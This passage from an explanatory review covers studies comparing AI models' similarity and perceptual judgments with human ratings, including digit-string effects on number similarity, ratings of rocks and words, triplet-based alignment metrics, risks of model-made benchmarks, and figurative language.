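Averaged over the six models, numerical distance alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and Levenshtein distance alone for about 21%. Together they accounted for 73%. So the models mostly treated the numbers as quantities, but their ratings also depended on how similar the numbers were as strings of digits.

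When the researchers labelled the numbers as integers in the prompt, using the programming term *int()*, the share of variation explained by Levenshtein distance fell to about 16%. It rose to 31% when they labelled the numbers as strings, using *str()*. The effect persisted when they wrote the numbers in base 4 or base 8. For Llama 3.1 70B, Levenshtein distance explained 11% of the variation in base 10 and 37% in base 4, where it explained more than numerical distance did.

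The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a model's internal values, to recover each kind of distance from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The numerical probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the true numerical distances, but also at 0.39 with the Levenshtein distances. The two kinds of distance are therefore mixed in the model's internal representation as well as in its answers.

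Judging numbers by their digits can also lead to mistakes. In one test, a model had to choose which of two test tubes, containing a chemical at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to the required 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly in 37% of such cases with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o almost never did (0.02% and 0.41%), even though the digits had strongly affected its similarity ratings. Ratings given without context are therefore a poor guide to what a model will do when the context makes clear which kind of similarity matters.

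The study compared the models with formulas, not with people's ratings of the same pairs. A person asked without context how similar 100 and 200 are might also notice that they share two digits, so some of the effect may resemble human judgment.

### Tests with later models

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. Later studies have tested somewhat newer models, and have also used larger sets of items.

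Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, gave five models 360 photographs of rocks. The models rated each rock on ten dimensions, such as lightness and roughness, rather than comparing pairs. Twenty people had also rated the rocks on these dimensions. GPT-4o did best overall. Without example images, its correlation with the average human rating ranged from 0.61 for how organised the texture looked to 0.89 for both lightness and grain.

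On seven of the ten dimensions, GPT-4o matched the average rating of all 20 people better than a typical individual matched the average of the other 19. But on every dimension, when the people were split into two groups of ten, the groups' averages agreed with each other more closely than GPT-4o agreed with the full average. GPT-4o could thus reasonably replace one rater, but not a panel of ten. Showing it examples of low, medium and high values made little difference. Averaging its possible answers, weighted by their probability, improved its results slightly.

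In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), GPT-4o and versions of Llama 4, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 directly rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of rock images. GPT-4o's ratings clustered nearer the low end of the nine-point scale than people's did, and the researchers tried adding a sentence to the prompt saying that most ratings should fall near the middle. Shifting all the ratings equally would not affect a correlation, but squeezing them into a few values loses distinctions between pairs.

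A broader test suggests that text conveys some aspects of experience much better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words on 18 dimensions. Some dimensions were fairly abstract, such as how positive a word is. Others concerned the senses or movement, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

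The researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 combinations of model and dimension for the abstract dimensions, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of the sensory and movement cases involved GPT-4. These results are compatible with the high correlations for pitch and colour, because rating how strongly a word is tied to a sense is a different task from comparing two sensations. But they are a good reason not to generalise from a few colours and tones to sensory knowledge as a whole.

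*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, a 2023 preprint by Xu, Peng and colleagues, also bears on whether training on images matters. In the preprint, the correlation with human ratings of visual experience was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. In the published analysis, GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the dimensions most closely related to vision. Closeness to vision explained 70% of the variation in those gains, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Because it covers 18 dimensions, this analysis is a better test of image training than one set of 14 colours, and it counts against the claim that images made no special difference.

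Other results suggest that images matter less. GPT-4 also reached the human level of agreement on taste, which is almost unrelated to vision in people's ratings. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4 in a supplementary test by Xu and colleagues. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* that GPT-4o, which can also process audio and video, was no better than GPT-4 at capturing how strongly words evoke the senses. Better training on text could therefore explain much of GPT-4's improvement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) suggest in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* using models that each capture a single sense, such as hearing or smell, to find out what each contributes.

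The weakness on sensory words may be fixable. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's predictions of such ratings. This could help researchers collect fewer ratings, but it would not raise the lower bound on how much sensory information text contains, because the model would have learned partly from the ratings.

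## Using these methods to measure how human-like a model's representations are

Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, set out three steps for measuring the representational alignment of two systems, such as a person and a language model:

1. Find a way to infer each system's hidden representation, usually from similarity judgments.
2. Pick a metric for comparing the two representations.
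3. Measure alignment in several domains, since a model can match people on pitch and not on timbre.

Both language methods help with the first step. Researchers can prompt a model for similarity judgments even when its internal values are not public, as with GPT-4's ratings of colours and tones. Descriptions replace some of the human ratings, which makes it cheaper to add new domains.

Neuroscientists use the same approach to compare brains. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes a study in which researchers showed the same pictures to monkeys and people, recording the monkeys' brain activity with electrodes and the people's with a scanner. The two kinds of signal are not directly comparable, but the researchers could still check whether pictures that produced similar activity in one species also did so in the other. The survey distinguishes this kind of measurement from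 bringing two systems' representations into a shared space and from changing one system to make it more like the other.

### Counting agreements on triplets

The metric in the second step can be a correlation, as in the studies above. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) also uses a simpler metric, based on triplet judgments. A triplet judgment is a judgment of whether item A is closer to B or to C. Representational alignment is the share of all n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triplet judgments for a set of n items on which the two systems agree.

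The earlier example with a tiger, a leopard, a horse and a chair gives 12 questions. Three involve a tie, either in people's ratings or in the prediction. The prediction agrees with people on the other nine, so its alignment is 1, although its r was only 0.94. Triplets record which item is closer but not by how much.

Measuring alignment with triplets loses some information. Across the models in the study, triplet alignment correlated almost perfectly with alignment measured by rank correlation (0.992), but less closely with alignment measured by Pearson's r (0.824). Of the three measures, Pearson's r also best predicted how well the models performed on other tasks, so the size of people's ratings seems to matter as well as their order.

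### Why alignment might help a model learn

Sucholutsky and Griffiths think alignment matters because it affects how well two agents can communicate, cooperate and learn from each other. They imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a 21st-century chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist would probably learn little, because he has the wrong idea of which substances and changes are alike.

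They make this precise with a game. Alice sees a new object, and Bob has to work out where it belongs among objects they both know. Alice can only answer triplet questions, such as whether the new object is closer to the horse or to the chair. If Bob represents the objects differently, some share ε of her answers will be wrong for him. This is equivalent to sending bits down a noisy channel that flips each one with probability ε. The capacity of such a channel, in useful bits per answer, is

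C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the number of answers Bob needs grows in proportion to 1/C.

| Triplets on which they disagree | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 times |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 1 | 1 times |

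The table is symmetric because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them. At 50% disagreement, the answers carry no information. A category label is equivalent to a set of triplets (this picture is closer to the tigers than to the horses, and so on), so the same reasoning applies to learning from labelled examples. Performance at learning from a few examples should therefore be U-shaped when plotted against alignment, with the lowest point in the middle.

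### The test on 491 vision models

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured the alignment of 491 image networks on the six sets of photographs from Peterson and colleagues, using more than 425,000 human ratings as the benchmark rather than similarity scores estimated from language. They then measured how well each network learned 100 categories of small photographs from 1 to 80 examples per category.

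The five most aligned networks learned best at every number of examples. Networks with low alignment also tended to do better than those in the middle. The same order appeared when the researchers tested the networks on unusual versions of familiar categories. These are the shares of images that each group classified correctly, with alignment measured by Pearson's r:

| Test images | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
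|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

These differences are large, but they come from groups of five networks and do not account for some networks being better classifiers in general. Across all 491 networks, after correcting for general classification ability, the correlation between accuracy on these images and squared distance from the average alignment was only 0.15 to 0.24. When the networks learned from a single example per category, alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in performance. The relationship was weaker for items of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used to measure alignment.

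The results fit the theory less well than they seem to. In the theory, performance is worst at 50% agreement with people, but the researchers measured each network's distance from the average network. Image networks' similarity scores usually correlate positively with people's, so the average network probably agrees with people on well over half the triplets. If so, the theory predicts that performance should keep falling as agreement drops below the average, and that only networks that disagree with people more often than not would be on the far side of the U.

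The good performance at low alignment, on the left side of the U, may simply reflect a few network designs rather than an advantage of being unlike people. Networks of the same design tended to cluster together. All the BEiT networks had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, while almost all of the MobileNets had low to medium alignment and learned poorly.

The benefit of high alignment is better supported, though Sucholutsky and Griffiths didn't change a network's alignment to see whether its learning improved. They conclude that alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They also expect it to help little with problems such as protein folding, where human similarity judgments are a poor guide.

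### Similar representations and shared values

Human-like similarity scores may also help a program learn what people value. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) gave a simple learning program 50 morally relevant actions and a matrix of similarity scores for them, taken from one of various language models. The program chose actions and received people's moral ratings of them as rewards. With a more human-like matrix, it chose fewer immoral actions while learning and made better choices among actions it had not tried. They repeated this for ten kinds of judgment, including fairness and honesty. The one clear exception was how difficult an action is, where a more human-like matrix did not significantly improve choices among new actions.

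But the program got its values from the ratings, not from the matrix. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the predicted ratings of new actions are K\*ᵀK⁻¹y, where K and K\* hold similarities between actions and y holds the ratings received so far. Reversing the sign of every rating in y reverses the sign of every prediction without changing the similarities, so two agents can agree completely on which actions are alike and still hold opposite values. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment, but the experiment better supports Wynn and colleagues' weaker description of it as "helpful (although not sufficient)".

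### The risk of a model-made benchmark

Since descriptions can replace human ratings, it is tempting to use them for the benchmark too. A researcher with 50,000 images could compute similarity scores from captions and test new models against those. The trouble is that two high correlations can still leave a lot of room for error. If the stand-in has a correlation of a with people, and a model has a correlation of b with the stand-in, the model's correlation with people can lie anywhere in the range

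ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The tag-based scores for videos had a correlation of 0.74 with people's ratings. A model that has a correlation of 0.90 with those scores could therefore have a correlation with people's ratings anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.96. A model that has a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings could have a correlation as low as 0.49 with the tag-based scores, and so rank below a much worse model. Noise in the human averages explains some of the gap between 0.74 and 1, so the tag-based scores are probably closer to people's underlying judgments than 0.74 suggests, but the range would still be wide.

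A model may also share the stand-in's errors. Suppose the captions of two quite different chairs both say "wooden chair". Caption-based scores would rate the chairs as nearly identical, as would another model that works from text. An image network that captured the difference would score lower even though it was right. The benchmark would therefore make text models look more human-like than they are.

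The safest remedy is to keep real human ratings as the benchmark, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths did for the 491 networks. Estimating a correlation doesn't require a full matrix. For 1,000 video clips, a researcher could draw 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs at random and collect five ratings of each. At the rates in the ICLR study, this would cost about $200, compared with $100,000 for all the pairs, and would estimate a correlation of around 0.7 to within about 0.03. The researcher could still use descriptions to get the other 498,500 scores for purposes such as exploring the data.

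### Averages and individuals

Even benchmarks built from real ratings usually average them over many people, and a model that matches the average may not resemble any one person. Ogg and Wolmetz (2024), in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, had GPT models rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 67 words or images. To simulate different participants, they gave the model a title and surname, such as Dr. Nguyen, for each run and used a setting that makes answers more varied.

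GPT-4's average ratings of the words had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's, up from 0.46 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4's simulated participants differed less from one another than real people did, and no model matched both how much people typically agree and how widely that agreement ranges. A surname gives a model very little information about a person, so richer descriptions might work better.

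*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) reports a similar result for smaller language models. The models often agreed with the majority of people about which terms were most alike, but similarities in the models' internal representations poorly predicted how much people disagreed.

How human-like a model appears can depend on which people supplied the ratings, because people can attach different meanings to the same words. According to the survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, people are more likely to misunderstand each other when these meanings differ. The survey also describes a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages, in which words for numbers and kinship were much better aligned than words for common actions.

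### What predicts a human-like score

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested which of 77 open models come closest to people. They asked each model about 35,000 triplets drawn from 128 everyday objects, such as a lion and a banjo, and turned its answers into a map of the objects. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled this map to fit one based on 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. Each model's score was the share of the variation in the human map that its own map explained.

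The strongest predictor of a high score was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Larger models also tended to score higher (r = 0.45), but the number of parameters added little predictive power once the researchers accounted for other features, such as embedding size. Training on images gave no advantage and predicted a lower score after the same adjustment, though few of the models had such training.

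Generally more capable models did not always score higher either. GPT-5.4, which the researchers added for comparison, scored below some open models with much weaker benchmark results. FastText, a far smaller model that gives each word one fixed embedding, did notably well. This resembles the finding that an image network's accuracy at classifying photographs is a poor predictor of how well it matches people's similarity judgments.

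The effect of instruction tuning is hard to interpret because the test relied on prompting. A model that often fails to answer the question properly will produce a noisy map, whatever it represents internally. Scores on the map comparison also correlated at 0.68 with scores on an instruction-following benchmark. Some of the apparent gain in human-likeness may therefore just be a gain in answering questions. The evidence is also correlational, as Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge. Establishing what causes the gain would require training models that differ in only one respect.

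### Matching ratings without matching structure

A model can give human-like ratings of single items and still relate the items to each other differently. For rocks, the models tested seem to relate the items much as people do. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* reports that the main axes of maps built from the models' similarity ratings corresponded strongly to those of people's perceptual map.

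The evidence is more mixed for figurative language. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues compared 211 students with GPT-4 and three smaller models in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, a preprint first released in January 2026. They used 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm and Gen Z slang such as "This food is gas". Each sentence had a profile of 40 ratings, one for each question about it, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning. The researchers first correlated the models' average ratings for each type of sentence with people's. Then they calculated the distance between each pair of sentences' profiles, and tested whether sentences that were close together for people were also close for the models.

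The models generally matched people's ratings better than they matched people's similarity structure. With the first prompt, GPT-4's correlations with people on ordinary, meaningful sentences ran from about 0.60 to 0.90 for the ratings and from about 0.50 to 0.85 for the structure. The gap was much wider for Llama 3.2, the smallest model, whose structure for sarcastic sentences had almost no correlation with people's (0.007). Among three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, size made little difference to how well the structure matched people's.

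Bollepally and colleagues suggest that similar outputs may come from different underlying representations. But they base both of their measures on the models' ratings and don't examine the models' internal representations. The first measure averages over all the sentences of a type, which removes much of the noise, while the second compares individual sentences. A model would therefore probably score somewhat lower on the second even if it organised the sentences as people do.

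Comparing two groups of people should show how much of a drop to expect, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how well people agreed on the structure, 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. GPT-4 is well short of the higher range, but with the second prompt, which asked for a rating and a one-sentence reason, it scored 0.60 to 0.85, which overlaps with the lower range.
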